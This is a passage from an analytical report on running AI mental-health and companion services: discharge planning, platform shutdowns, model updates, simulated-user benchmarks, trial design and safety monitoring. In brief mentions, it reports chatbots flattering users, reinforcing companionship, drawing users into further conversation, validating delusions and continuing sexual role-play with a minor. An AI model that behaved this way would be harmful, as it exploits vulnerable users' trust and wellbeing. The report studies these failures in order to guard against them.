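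Users who are attached to a chatbot may find it hard to leave even when they want to. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots, describes users who felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing offline relationships. One user said the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. A service can address the guilt by explaining that the software doesn't get lonely while users are away. It can also prepare them for how people ordinarily behave, for example by warning them that a friend may take a day or two to reply.

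### Paying for people to leave

If these methods work, Graham will probably spend less time with the system and may cancel his subscription. A provider that depends on subscriptions has a reason to weaken the suggestions or to bring him back afterwards. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions described constant follow-up questions that drew them into further conversation. When one user left for school, his companion said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone.

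That invitation is similar to asking Graham on Thursday whether he texted Neil. But Graham can answer with one tap and close the app, whereas the companion used the school day as material for another conversation. Flourish prompted students to connect with other people, but it also rewarded chats and other activities in the app with badges and a streak counter. A provider could drop the streak or pause it whenever a user is with friends.

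The Mexican trial suggests that continued use is a poor guide to benefit. Among the women with access, 82% used Mindsurf in the first week and only 10% did by week 26, yet the group's improvement in mental health largely persisted. After three months, the researchers randomly extended access for half of these women, who spent 68 more minutes on the app (39% more) but gained no additional benefit. Angelucci and colleagues warn that a company charging subscriptions may earn only a fraction of the value it creates if most of the gains come in the first weeks. Mindsurf sells mainly to institutions, at about $1 per user per month, which makes its income less dependent on keeping each user talking.

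A commissioner could instead pay partly by outcome. Suppose the depression service receives a fixed fee for each patient and another $45 if, three months after the course, the patient reports at least two more welcome conversations a week than at the start. The provider would then have a reason to help Graham return to the quiz. But some patients would have improved anyway, just as loneliness fell among the students waiting for Flourish. The commissioner would therefore need a comparison group and should pay only for improvement beyond that group's.

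Payment by outcome can also discourage a provider from accepting isolated people. Suppose the provider receives $45 for each patient who reaches the target. If 60% of patients with friends nearby reach it, they bring in an average of $27 each. If only 20% of isolated patients do, they bring in an average of $9 each and probably need more staff time. The commissioner could raise the payment to $135 for each isolated patient who reaches the target, which would raise their average to $27 as well. The provider might then exaggerate how isolated its patients are, so someone else should assess their isolation.

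The outcome a contract pays for matters as much as the amount it pays. Angelucci and colleagues estimated that attending psychotherapy explained at most 5% of the improvement in mental health, so a contract that paid only for attendance would have missed most of Mindsurf's benefit. A target for conversations would penalise the provider when Aisha stops speaking to her parents. Each patient could instead agree a goal with a clinician at the start, and an independent interviewer could later ask whether they had reached it. Patients should know that their answer won't affect their care, or they may feel obliged to report a friendship for the provider's sake.

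Most of the fee should remain fixed. Maria's call to introduce a patient to the walking group takes 20 minutes whether or not he still attends a month later, and a provider paid only for results might cut these calls first.

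## Ending the service

Graham's course can end in a planned discharge, which he and a clinician prepare together, or in provider withdrawal, which affects all users at about the same time, including those who are struggling badly.

### Planned discharge

Psychotherapists usually start talking about the ending well before the last session. They agree with the client on what would count as being ready to stop. They also space the later sessions further apart, which lets the client get through a bad week alone and still discuss it at the next session. Before therapy ends, they write a relapse plan with the client, set a follow-up date and explain how to come back.

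Much of this is clinical custom, and some of it may not apply to software. But participants' sadness rose late in Kirk's trial, just before they lost daily access, which is a reason to reduce contact earlier.

The depression service planned four conversations a week for all 12 weeks, so it would end abruptly. It could instead offer four a week until week 8, two a week in weeks 9 and 10, and one a week in weeks 11 and 12. This would reduce the total from 48 conversations to 38. At week 12, a clinician meets the patient and checks five things. The thresholds are illustrative.

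| Criterion | What the clinician looks for |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | PHQ-9 scores in weeks 10 and 12 both below 5, or both below 10 and at least 5 points lower than at the start |
| Safety | No thoughts of suicide or self-harm since week 8, and no unresolved alert |
| Human support | The patient can name someone they would tell if their mood fell, and has spoken to that person in the past two weeks |
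| Managing alone | The patient used an exercise without a prompt in week 11 or 12 |
| Preparation | A written relapse plan, a follow-up date and the patient's agreement |

Requiring two scores below the threshold is safer than requiring one, because a patient who is still unwell can have a good fortnight. If such a patient scores below the threshold 30% of the time, they would do so twice in a row only 9% of the time if the scores were independent. The real figure would be higher, since good fortnights tend to follow one another.

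The human support criterion needs some flexibility, or a patient with no friends could never leave the service. A nurse who phones every Friday can count as support. The number of people doesn't matter much, as long as at least one of them would notice if something were wrong.

Graham scored 13 at the start and 7 and 6 on the last two questionnaires. He has been to the quiz twice and names Neil. The early signs in his relapse plan are ignoring messages and lying awake after three. If they appear, he will restart the sleep exercise and tell Neil. If they last two weeks, he will ring Maria. She will call him in weeks 16 and 24 anyway, and for six months he can return without a new referral.

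The final meeting takes 20 minutes and the two follow-up calls take 10 minutes each, for a total of 40 minutes per patient. That is almost as much clinician time as the 41 minutes that oversight takes over the whole course. With 83 patients finishing each week, it adds about 55 hours a week. If the contract doesn't pay for those hours, the course will probably end with an automated email.

#### Patients who have not improved

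A fixed course tempts the provider to treat week 12 as success for everyone. Some patients will need something else.

| Position at week 12 | Next step |
|---|---|
| Improving, but above the threshold | One four-week extension, if the clinician can say what the extra time should achieve |
| Well, but without human support | The exercises end; staff keep calling until another person or group is in place |
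| No better, or worse | A new assessment and referral to human treatment |
| Stopped using the system | A call to find out whether the patient recovered or gave up |

Repeating the same course is rarely the best option for someone it didn't help. The diagnosis may be wrong, or the patient may have a problem that no exercise can change. In the Mexican trial, extra access brought no additional benefit, which also counts against automatic extensions.

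The referral may take longer than the extension. If the local therapist has a ten-week waiting list, the service should continue the diary, the fortnightly questionnaire and regular calls from Maria until the first appointment. The provider should report these patients as unfinished cases, because otherwise it could improve its discharge rate by giving up on people.

#### The stored record

Under its memory rules, the service deletes most of its data on Graham when he is discharged and leaves his scores with the clinic. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, warns that data kept indefinitely can leave a system "tracking a user who has since changed". If Graham comes back next year, the service shouldn't start by assuming that he is avoiding Neil.

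Deleting all of a user's records also has a drawback, because he would have to explain himself again if he returned. The service can give him a two-page summary of his goal, the exercises that helped and his relapse plan. He owns the summary and can hand it over if he comes back.

### When the need does not end

Discharge criteria make no sense for the man with chronic lung disease, because he may need his breathing coach for life. The choice is between setting a fixed end date, which he could ask to extend, and having a human regularly decide whether to renew the service.

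A fixed end date forces somebody to make a decision. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the absence of a natural endpoint among traits that may harm users, though it calls its account of causes and effects speculative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues sketch a cloud-shaped companion with a built-in life cycle, so the user knows from the first day that it will end. A fixed end might suit a companion chatbot for a student's first term away from home. The man with lung disease, however, would lose something useful on an arbitrary day, and the people least able to fill in an extension form would be most likely to lose the service.

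Renewal avoids this but takes staff time. A clinic with 200 such users that spends 20 minutes on each quarterly review needs about 267 hours a year. If 150 of them are stable and move to annual reviews, the total falls to about 117 hours. Renewal can also become a formality, so the reviewer should ask questions that might lead to a change:

- Does the system still do the task it was approved for?
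- Has it taken over anything that a person used to do and that the user misses?
- What would the user do if it stopped working tomorrow?

The service also needs a rule for missed reviews. If support stops automatically, the man could lose his breathing coach because a nurse is on sick leave, but nobody has to hold the review if support continues. A reasonable compromise is to keep the approved functions running, add no new ones, and notify a named manager, who must arrange the review within a month.

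On balance, renewal is better when the need is lasting and the task is narrow. An end date is better when the aim is recovery or learning, or when the system mainly provides company to someone who could find it elsewhere. The 82-year-old woman falls between these cases. She and her daughter could review the companion every six months, when they go over her consent to share information, and she may reasonably decide to keep the companion permanently.

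### When the provider withdraws

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) compares the withdrawal of a platform with human loss. People who lose someone have often been prepared for it, for example by an illness or by contact that gradually became rarer, or can hope for a reunion. Users of a withdrawn platform may have neither preparation nor hope of a reunion.

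#### China's regulatory transition

Five Chinese agencies issued measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, which led several companies to withdraw similar products within weeks. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how users discussed the withdrawals on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. They searched for posts from 10 April to 10 August and used a language model to narrow 4,035 posts to 1,556 that seemed relevant. From these they drew a varied sample of 120. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 had disappeared, so they analysed the remaining 89 posts, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

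The companies withdrew "agents", characters that users had created. Some were lovers or friends, and others stood in for dead relatives or pets. Arrangements differed between companies.

| Service | Agents ended | Earliest known notice | Access to conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Unclear | No longer displayed after closure; users advised to copy them first |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | Reported by 4 July | Announced viewing and saving until 15 October |
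| Qianwen (Alibaba) | 10 or 15 July, as reports differ | Reported by 4 July | Export before closure only |

Many users kept their records but still felt they had lost the companion. Those who moved a character to another service checked whether it remembered their shared past and spoke as it had before. One found it referred to events that had never happened. Another said its changed manner was like losing a lover a second time. But some transfers worked, and one user reported that the conversation still flowed and the old details were there.

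Some people kept their original accounts in case the character returned. Others who had a computer and knew how rebuilt the character on it. Volunteers shared export tools and helped strangers sort their chat histories. A few users said goodbye, and others cancelled subscriptions or tried new characters.

Users also argued about who was to blame. The measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, and Maoxiang, another ByteDance product, kept running with adjustments. Some users concluded that ByteDance wanted to move them to Maoxiang. Others replied that the two products had different safeguards. Yuan and colleagues stress that such posts can't show a company's motives or prove that the law required any particular closure.

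Their study can't establish how common severe distress was either. People who post about a loss may differ from those who delete the app without much concern, and some commenters may never have had a companion. The evidence is weakest for the period after the shutdown, because 14 of the 34 posts sampled from that period had disappeared.

#### GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5 and removed most users' access. After protests, it restored GPT-4o as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from a nine-day period around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote to a companion named Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

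Of the posts that described the change as forced, 52% demanded rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts described it that way, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that some of the anger was about having no say. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, includes comments in both languages asking for the old model as an option.

OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January, effective 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its style. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

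OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April. That gave them seven weeks longer than people who used it as a friend. Organisations need time to rebuild their tools, but the extension shows that a staged withdrawal was technically possible.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the protest's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only 2% were mainly about what to use instead. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, so they reflect the views of a committed group. Some users tried to recreate the model themselves, as Quiroz-Gutierrez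 (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

#### Woebot and Character.AI

The therapy chatbot Woebot closed in a more orderly way. Its maker emailed users in April 2025 that the app would close on 30 June, giving them nine weeks' notice, much more than GPT-4o's users got. They could download their conversations until then, and the company promised to anonymise account data after 31 July, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). A repost of a STAT newsletter, *Breaking News* (2025), attributes the closure to the founder's difficulties with FDA requirements. New Atlas cites a 2021 study that found users had formed a therapeutic bond with Woebot, but there seems to be no study of how they fared after it closed.

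Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 on 25 November 2025, for their safety. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who support the ban, found that some users described it as "absolute hell". Their study examines posts about many kinds of endings on five Reddit forums and has the same weaknesses as the other studies of public posts. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that the ban was easy to evade because young people could sign up with a false age.

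Teenagers have mixed views of such restrictions. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, some supported sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. One had told a chatbot that they were underage, and it carried on with sexual role-play. But users who relied on a chatbot to cope felt that a total ban took away their way of coping, and they asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. One user left rather than submit to a face check. A justified restriction can therefore hurt some of the people it protects, but the operator can reduce that harm without dropping the restriction.

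### What an operator owes its users

None of these studies compared different ways of closing a service, so the evidence describes the harm better than it identifies a remedy. Yuan and colleagues present their recommendations as untested. The table applies the main duties to the depression service.

| Duty | What the provider does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Stops admissions and gives 16 weeks' warning | Users' accounts of sudden loss; the length is a judgement |
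| Clear explanation | States what will stop, when, and whether it is final | Observational evidence from Reddit |
| Export | Offers a readable copy and a structured file, and keeps them available for three months after closure | Users' reports of missing records; respect for their control over their own history |
| Referral | Arranges a warm handoff for everyone still in treatment | Low uptake of ordinary referrals; duty of care |
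| Reduced service | Spaces out conversations, then leaves the diary and exercises available | Analogy with psychotherapy |
| Users at risk | Has clinicians phone them before the general announcement | Mostly ethical argument |

A service with a fixed course can base its notice period on how long current patients need to finish. If the 1,000 patients are spread evenly over 12 weeks and admissions stop immediately, everyone can finish within 12 weeks, or 16 for those with an extension. With nine weeks' notice, as at Woebot, about 250 patients would lose the service partway through. With two weeks, about 833 would. An open-ended service has no fixed length, so its notice should cover the time it takes to replace what the user relies on. The 82-year-old woman, for example, can't set up another tablet reminder by herself, and her daughter may need to visit to do it.

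Whether the ending is final also matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to undo it, while those who accepted it as permanent tended to reflect and move on. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new chatbot, watched the character fail again and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop". It may instead be that people who aren't ready to let go prefer to think a change is reversible. Still, an operator shouldn't hint at a return it isn't planning.

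This finding complicates the duty to export. An exported file may let one person keep a treasured conversation but lead another to try repeatedly, without success, to revive the companion. Withholding the file would be a poor solution, because the history is part of the user's life and some transfers succeed. The operator can instead explain that another system may behave differently, and offer separate versions for reading and for transfer. It could also offer an optional last conversation. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of the same study, lists the study's other recommendations, including gradual "sunset modes".

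A referral should lead to help that suits the user. Doubao's notice directed users to Maoxiang to create new agents, which may have been convenient for ByteDance, but it did not guarantee that they could move their existing ones.

Some evidence helps identify users at risk. De Freitas describes research in which people who called a chatbot an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health after an unwelcome update. The argument for helping users at risk is ethical, based on the duty of care that Manzini and colleagues say developers owe to users who have come to rely on them. In the depression service, clinicians might first phone anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, a rising score or no named contact. Calling 100 patients for 15 minutes each would take 25 hours. A companion app with no clinical records can't make such a list, so it should include crisis numbers and a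 staffed contact line in every notice.

Sometimes an operator has to end the service immediately, for example because the system is giving dangerous advice about medication. Human contact then has to replace the notice period. Staff would phone the patients at risk that day and send the others an explanation and a number to ring.

A failing company may be unable to pay for support when its service ends. When Embodied abruptly shut down Moxie, a robot that taught children social skills, videos showed children sobbing and pleading for it to be saved. *I Don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of that closure, notes that no single party was clearly responsible for the children. A commissioner can assign that responsibility in the contract and could hold money for closing support in a separate account from the start. For example, a 30-minute closing call to each of 1,000 patients would take 500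 hours and cost $30,000 at $60 an hour, or $30 per patient.

### Updates that change the system's character

Users can lose the companion they knew even if the service stays open. After Replika's update in 2023, companions that had taken part in sexual role-play replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses the term "identity discontinuity" for the sense that the companion is no longer the same. De Freitas reports that Replika users expressed more sadness and loss after this update than ChatGPT users did after the switch to GPT-5. When Replika users imagined losing their companion, they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though less than a pet.

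Some changes that users dislike are improvements. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering, and users who enjoyed the flattery may have missed it. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. There may be good safety reasons for this, but the tone changes just as the user confides something painful.

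Users' descriptions of a change can also mislead developers. Many users called GPT-4o's successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, disputes that description in its title. If it is right, making the new model sound warmer might not restore what people missed.

The depression service can avoid most mid-course changes by starting new patients on the updated version and letting current patients finish on the old one. The changeover then takes 12 weeks, or 16 with extensions. A safety fix is too urgent for this and should go to all patients immediately, with a short explanation.

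This only works if the old version stays available. Wu notes that on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the developer version that tracked the model in ChatGPT, without offering a fixed copy of its later behaviour. A provider that had built on it could not have kept its system unchanged. The contract with the supplier should therefore name a fixed version and a retirement date at least 16 weeks after any notice.

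The home companion needs simpler arrangements. If an update will change its voice, the company should tell the woman and her daughter a few weeks ahead and let the woman hear the new voice first. If she prefers the old voice, she should be able to keep it unless there is a safety reason not to.

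## Testing the service before and after release

A contract for a fixed version stops the depression service from changing unexpectedly, but the provider still has to find out whether that version is safe and useful. Tests with simulated users can reveal dangerous replies before a patient sees them. A trial can establish whether patients do better with the service than without it. Some harms are too rare or too slow to show up in either, so the provider has to keep monitoring the service after release.

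### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person from a written description, called a persona. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. The test has 100 personas, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Traits such as age, isolation and money worries vary at random, and clinicians checked the final list.

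Early personas wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. To make them sound more like real users, the team told them to write more like their characters and to leave once they had nothing more to gain. Many then left in apparent frustration.

Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, with up to 30 turns each. A second language model, the judge, then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation. Most are yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. The judge assesses whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and stayed within the limits of an AI. Testing one chatbot cost about $220 in May 2026.

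#### How far to trust the judge

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with six clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the main judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

These averages hide some serious disagreements. When two clinicians differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four judge models the team tried found only 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus classed as harmful, so a judge would miss about 3 to 5 of every 20 such failures.

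Agreement also seemed to depend on which chatbot the judge was rating. It was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, although there were only 30 of each. A provider should therefore have its clinicians rate perhaps 50 conversations with its own system, including some that the judge passed.

The study tested an earlier version of VERA-MH with only ten personas. All six clinicians and everyone who wrote the two papers worked for Spring Health, which has its own wellness chatbot.

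#### What the benchmarks leave out

VERA-MH treats every conversation as the user's first, and it doesn't assess timers, pop-up messages or anything that human staff do. A service could therefore get a perfect score even if nobody read its alerts. The provider can test how staff respond to alerts with a drill. A staff member plays a patient like Denise at nine on a Tuesday evening, and again on a Sunday, while a colleague times how long the clinician on duty takes to call.

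A test for suicide risk also reveals little about flattery or simulated affection. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, wrote a benchmark for these behaviours. Its 368 messages cover 31 ways people treat a chatbot as a companion, drawn from 53 Reddit posts. In one message, the user says that the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. A judge model labels each of the chatbot's replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or being neutral.

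All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. The results are out of date because the models date from mid-2025, but a provider can still use the test messages. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the same labels with three judge models instead of one, and all three disagreed in only about 1.6% of cases. That makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't show that clinicians would choose the same ones.

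INTIMA scores replies to single messages, so it can't detect a system that becomes more affectionate over several weeks. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses whole conversations in Chinese and English, and is designed to separate a warm tone from useful help. It also corrects for judges that mark more harshly than others.

### Simulating months of use

Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, simulated 60 sessions between each user and an assistant with memory. They started from 22 people's donated chat histories, each covering at least six months, and varied tone and health knowledge to create 1,584 personas. In the 30th session, most of the simulated users had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Some never mentioned it again, while others returned to it up to three times and were recovering, stuck, torn between progress and hopelessness, or insisting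 that they were fine. Including control runs with no crisis, there were 14,256 simulations.

The team worked with clinicians to define stages of recovery and the advice that suited each one. They classed advice as premature if it pushed long-term plans on someone who still needed immediate support, and as lagging if it offered only short-term coping to someone ready for more.

In crisis conversations, excluding moments of acute danger, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in similar calm stretches. Premature advice was most common when the user's recovery had stalled. Only 1.8% of sessions contained advice that the clinicians' guide counted as unproductive, so a test that looked only for harmful replies would have made the assistant seem very safe. The assistant failed much more often by leaving out support that clinicians expected, usually a follow-up question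 or a plan for next steps.

| Crisis | Sessions with an omission, if the user never returned to the crisis | Sessions with an omission, if the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 82.7% | 66.8% |
| Self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 59.3% | 30.8% |

These percentages describe one assistant, built on the model Gemma 4, and language models did the labelling. Min and colleagues also warn against concluding that an assistant should always intervene more, since some people don't want to go back over a crisis.

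Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, also simulated the patient's life between sessions. Their 15 personas had alcohol use disorder and were due to attend four weekly sessions. A language model updated ten psychological states, such as hopelessness and craving, after each turn. After each session, it wrote an account of the following week, which could include a relapse, dropping out or suicide. Only 369 of a possible 720 sessions took place, because simulated patients who dropped out or died had no further sessions.

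The simulations tested ChatGPT, Gemini, a Character.AI "Psychologist" and a deliberately cruel chatbot therapist, whose simulated patients all dropped out after one session. Providers can include a cruel chatbot in their own tests, because a test that gives it a good score is useless. Some of the real systems also validated delusions or failed to calm a suicidal simulated patient. However, a language model generates the simulated relapses, so they can't predict how many real patients would relapse.

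Clinicians don't find simulated patients entirely convincing. In the study by Steenstra and colleagues, nine evaluators gave them an average of 3.77 out of 5 for realism. *SimAI* (2026) found that practitioners with two years' experience or less gave higher ratings than more experienced ones on some measures, including how much the patients would challenge a counsellor. A provider should therefore include experienced clinicians among its raters.

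Min and colleagues consider simulation better for learning how an AI system would behave than how a person would. A simulated patient doesn't actually neglect friends or lose sleep, so displacement and dependence have to be studied in real people.

The depression service could put 100 personas through its full course of 38 conversations, or 3,800 conversations in total. At VERA-MH's rate of about $1.10 a conversation, this would cost roughly $4,200, though a growing memory would raise the cost. The scripts should include a question about halving a tablet in week 3, a remark like Denise's in week 5 and a patient who is no better by week 12. The judge should score each course as a whole as well as each conversation, or it could miss a problem that develops slowly.

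### Choosing a comparison group

A trial of the depression service would randomly assign patients to either the service or an alternative, and would measure the service's effect relative to that alternative.

| Comparison | What a better result for the service establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Starting now is better than waiting | Whether attention or hope explains the benefit |
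| Another app, used for the same time | This service adds something that the other app lacks | Whether either is better than no app |
| Human contact | The service does better than that amount of contact | Whether more contact, or a more skilled helper, would do better |
| Usual care | Adding the service improves on what local patients already get | Which part of the service helped, and whether it would help elsewhere |

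Usual care is the most relevant comparison for a commissioner deciding whether to buy the service. But the service also includes about 81 minutes of clinician time per patient, 41 for oversight and 40 for discharge and follow-up. A third group could get 81 minutes of phone calls from a nurse and no software. If those patients did just as well, the commissioner could pay for the calls alone.

#### Choosing outcomes

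Tests should measure both what the service is meant to achieve and the harms it might cause. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists emotional dependence, the displacement of human relationships, the loss of skills and misplaced trust among the effects that appear or grow only with extended use. A single questionnaire in week 2 would come too early to detect most of them.

| Outcome | How to measure it | When |
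|---|---|---|
| Symptoms or skill | An interviewer who doesn't know the patient's group; for pupils, a paper test | Start and end |
| Managing unaided | Whether the patient copes with a bad week, or the pupil solves new problems, without the system | End, and again later |
| Hours with other people | A seven-day diary that also records whether the contact was welcome | Start, middle and end |
| Dependence | Questions about distress and difficulty when the person can't use any AI system | Middle, end and a month later |
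| State after the service ends | The same measures again | Six months later |

The questions about dependence have to cover any AI system, because patients in the comparison group haven't used the service but may have started using ChatGPT while they waited.

The researchers should name one main outcome before the trial starts. If they test five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A provider could then advertise whichever outcome happened to look good.

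### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, about the size of the loneliness effect in the experiment that took ChatGPT away. They choose 80% power, which means the trial would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. The number of people needed in each of two groups is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,570

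The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the difference would quadruple the number of participants needed, because the formula squares the difference. If the researchers expect a fifth of the participants to drop out, they need to recruit about 1,960 per group.

Most trials are much smaller. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials of generative AI chatbots with 6,314 participants, an average of about 225 per group if each trial had two groups. A simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations or more.

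The average effect across those trials was 0.30, but a new trial could plausibly find anything from −0.85 to 1.67. A commissioner therefore can't assume that a new product will match the average. Morgado adds that most of the trials lasted 12 weeks or less and few followed up with participants afterwards.

#### What repeated measurement gains

Much of the variation in patients' final scores existed before the trial began. Measuring everyone at the start lets researchers adjust for it and recruit fewer people. Measuring several times afterwards also averages out good and bad days. The table assumes a correlation of 0.7 between any two of a person's scores.

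| Measurements of each person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1,570 |
| At the start and the end | About 800 |
| At the start and four times afterwards | About 450 |

The last design detects an average difference over the four later measurements, so it could understate a benefit or harm that appears only at the end. The reduction in sample size is also smaller when scores are less stable. With a correlation of 0.4, measuring at the start and the end would still require about 1,320 people per group.

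A trial of the algebra tutor needs many more participants because it would assign whole classes, and pupils who share a teacher tend to have similar results. If a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, a trial with 30 pupils per class needs 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, times as many pupils as one that assigns pupils individually. That is about 6,100 pupils, or just over 200 classes, in each group. One school can't run such a trial, but it can ask for evidence from large trials and test its own pupils without the tutor's help.

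#### When to stop a trial

The researchers should also decide in advance when to look at the results. If they check five times and stop as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, the risk of a false positive rises to about 14%. Statisticians can set stricter thresholds for early checks, and an independent group should see the results first. If there is evidence of serious harm, nobody should wait for statistical significance before protecting patients.

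Even a good trial will often miss rare harms. If a service seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 450 people using it has about a 36% chance of including at least one such case. With 1,570 users, the chance is about 79%, but a single case may look like a coincidence.

### Monitoring after release

The depression service has 1,000 patients at a time, so problems that did not occur in its trial are likely to appear. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

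| What staff track | When they investigate |
|---|---|
| Harmful replies and near misses reported by patients or staff | Every time, within two working days |
| Requests outside the scope, in the weekly sample of 150 conversations | 9 or more in a week |
| Patients whose PHQ-9 score rises by 5 points or more | More than 70 in a fortnight |
| Patients who stop using the service | Twice the usual number; staff phone ten of them |
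| Patients whose weekly minutes have doubled since week 2 | A clinician asks each one about sleep and time with other people |

A threshold should allow for chance. If 2% of conversations normally include a request outside the scope, the weekly sample of 150 will contain three such conversations on average, and nine or more in fewer than 1% of weeks. If 50 patients normally get worse each fortnight, chance alone will rarely take the number above 70. A threshold of 55 would cause a false alarm about one fortnight in five, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

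Counts need interpretation as well. Few incident reports may mean that the service is safe, or that patients don't know how to complain.

Rising use is more worrying if the patient's relationship with the system has also changed. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes signs that can accompany dependence, such as when a person treats the chatbot as a genuine companion or leaves it to handle their emotions. A reviewer could look for these signs by reading six conversations in order from each of ten patients every month. At five minutes per conversation, this would take five hours a month.

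#### An automated safety monitor

Software can check many more conversations than staff can. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested ASTRA, a program that uses a language model to look for eight kinds of risk in a whole conversation. Four concern what the user writes and four the AI's replies. For the test, clinicians wrote 100 invented conversations and were told to make about half of the risks subtle. Human raters decided which risks each conversation contained.

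ASTRA identified every conversation in which the user indicated thoughts of self-harm, with no false alarms. The test included few such cases, so the true detection rate could be as low as 84%. ASTRA was less successful at judging the AI's replies, catching 74% of the conversations with a poor reply to self-harm and 68% of those with rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks. Szoke and colleagues say their results are not evidence that ASTRA is ready for real use.

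The depression service could make up for this weakness by using such a program to find users' statements and having clinicians judge the replies. If 30 conversations a week mention self-harm, reading them would take two and a half hours. The service would still need the weekly random sample to look for cases the program missed.

#### Rules for pausing the service

A provider that waits for a crisis before deciding what justifies a pause will be tempted to keep going, especially if it loses income by stopping. The depression service could adopt these rules before it admits anyone:

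- If the system describes a method of suicide or tells a patient to change a dose, staff switch off open conversation for everyone that day. The exercises, sleep diary and crisis numbers stay available.
- If a safety alert goes unread for more than an hour twice in one week, the provider admits no new patients until it has fixed the rota.
- If more than 70 patients get worse in two consecutive fortnights, admissions stop while clinicians review their cases.
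- Open conversation resumes only after staff have reproduced the fault, the corrected system has passed the simulations again, and a clinician with no financial stake has agreed.

If the service is paused, staff should phone the patients at highest risk, as they would in a sudden closure. The provider should also practise pausing the service, because a rule about pausing is little use if nobody on the night shift knows how to switch the service off.

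### Why a new model needs a new test

When a provider replaces the underlying language model, earlier test results apply to a system that patients no longer use. The new model may be better overall and still respond worse in a crisis. In the audit of how chatbots respond to refusals, for instance, the newer version in all five product lines stopped recommending outside help sooner than the older one.

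The testing software can also change, since companies may alter the closed models behind the simulated users and the judge without notice, as Belli and colleagues point out. A lower score could then reflect a stricter judge rather than a worse service. The provider should keep old conversations and have the new judge rescore them, to separate a change in the judge from a change in the service. Szoke and colleagues similarly warn that ASTRA's results may not carry over to another language model.

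Detecting small differences between versions requires larger tests. If the old version fails 4 of 200 simulated conversations and the new one fails 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the same failure rates held over 1,000 conversations per version, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance. At VERA-MH's rate, the larger test would cost about $1,100 per version, a small expense for a service with 1,000 patients.

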